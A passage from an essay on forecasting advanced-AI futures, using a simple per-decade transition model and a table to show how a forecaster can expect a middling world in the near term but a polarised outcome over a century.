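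Gradual disempowerment also makes a middling outcome harder to recognise. A society could be rich and peaceful in 2050 while its citizens had already lost the means to change course. Someone asked to rate that year might call it good, even though the worst was still to come.

### A moderate decade and a polarised century

An invented example shows how a middling outcome can be likely in the near future but unlikely in the distant future. Suppose a middling world has a 10% chance each decade of becoming permanently very good and a 10% chance of becoming permanently very bad. Its chance of still being middling after n decades is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% after one decade, 33% after five and 11% after ten.

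After a century, each extreme has a probability of about 45%, as in the polarised view in the first table of five outcomes. But the same person gives the middle a probability of 80% for the first decade. The worried participants in the extinction tournament could have been consistent in the same way.

The result depends entirely on the rates and on the assumption that nobody ever leaves an extreme. The table shows the probability of being in the middle under four sets of assumptions.

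| Assumption | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% per decade to each extreme, permanently | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 1% per decade to each extreme, permanently | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% to each extreme in the first decade, then half as much each decade | 80% | 66% | 65% |
| 10% per decade to each extreme, with a 20% chance per decade of returning | 80% | 54% | 50% |

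Three of the four rows are identical for the first decade, so we can't tell from someone's forecast for 2036 which of the three they believe. The second row is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, at least for the decades they discuss. They say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. The third row fits someone who thinks the danger is greatest when advanced AI arrives and falls once society has adapted.

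Extinction is permanent, so the last row makes sense only if "very bad" means something like a dictatorship that people can overthrow. Utopias may be less stable than disasters. If a very good world has a 20% chance each decade of slipping back to the middle, while a very bad one is permanent, the probabilities after a century are 19% for very good, 28% for middling and 53% for very bad, even though a middling world is equally likely to become either very good or very bad.

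Suppose that each decade the world has a 10% chance of reaching each extreme permanently, and that a gatekeeper adds a 5% chance of it becoming permanently middling. The long-run probabilities are then proportional to these rates, at 40% for each extreme and 20% for the middle.

Nobody has measured these rates, and a sensible forecaster would be unsure of them. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the first row of the table and a 50% chance to a middle that lasts forever. They should then see a 90% chance that the world is still middling in a decade and a 55% chance that it is in a century. After ten middling years, they should lower the chance that the first row is right to only 44%, and after 50 years to 25%.
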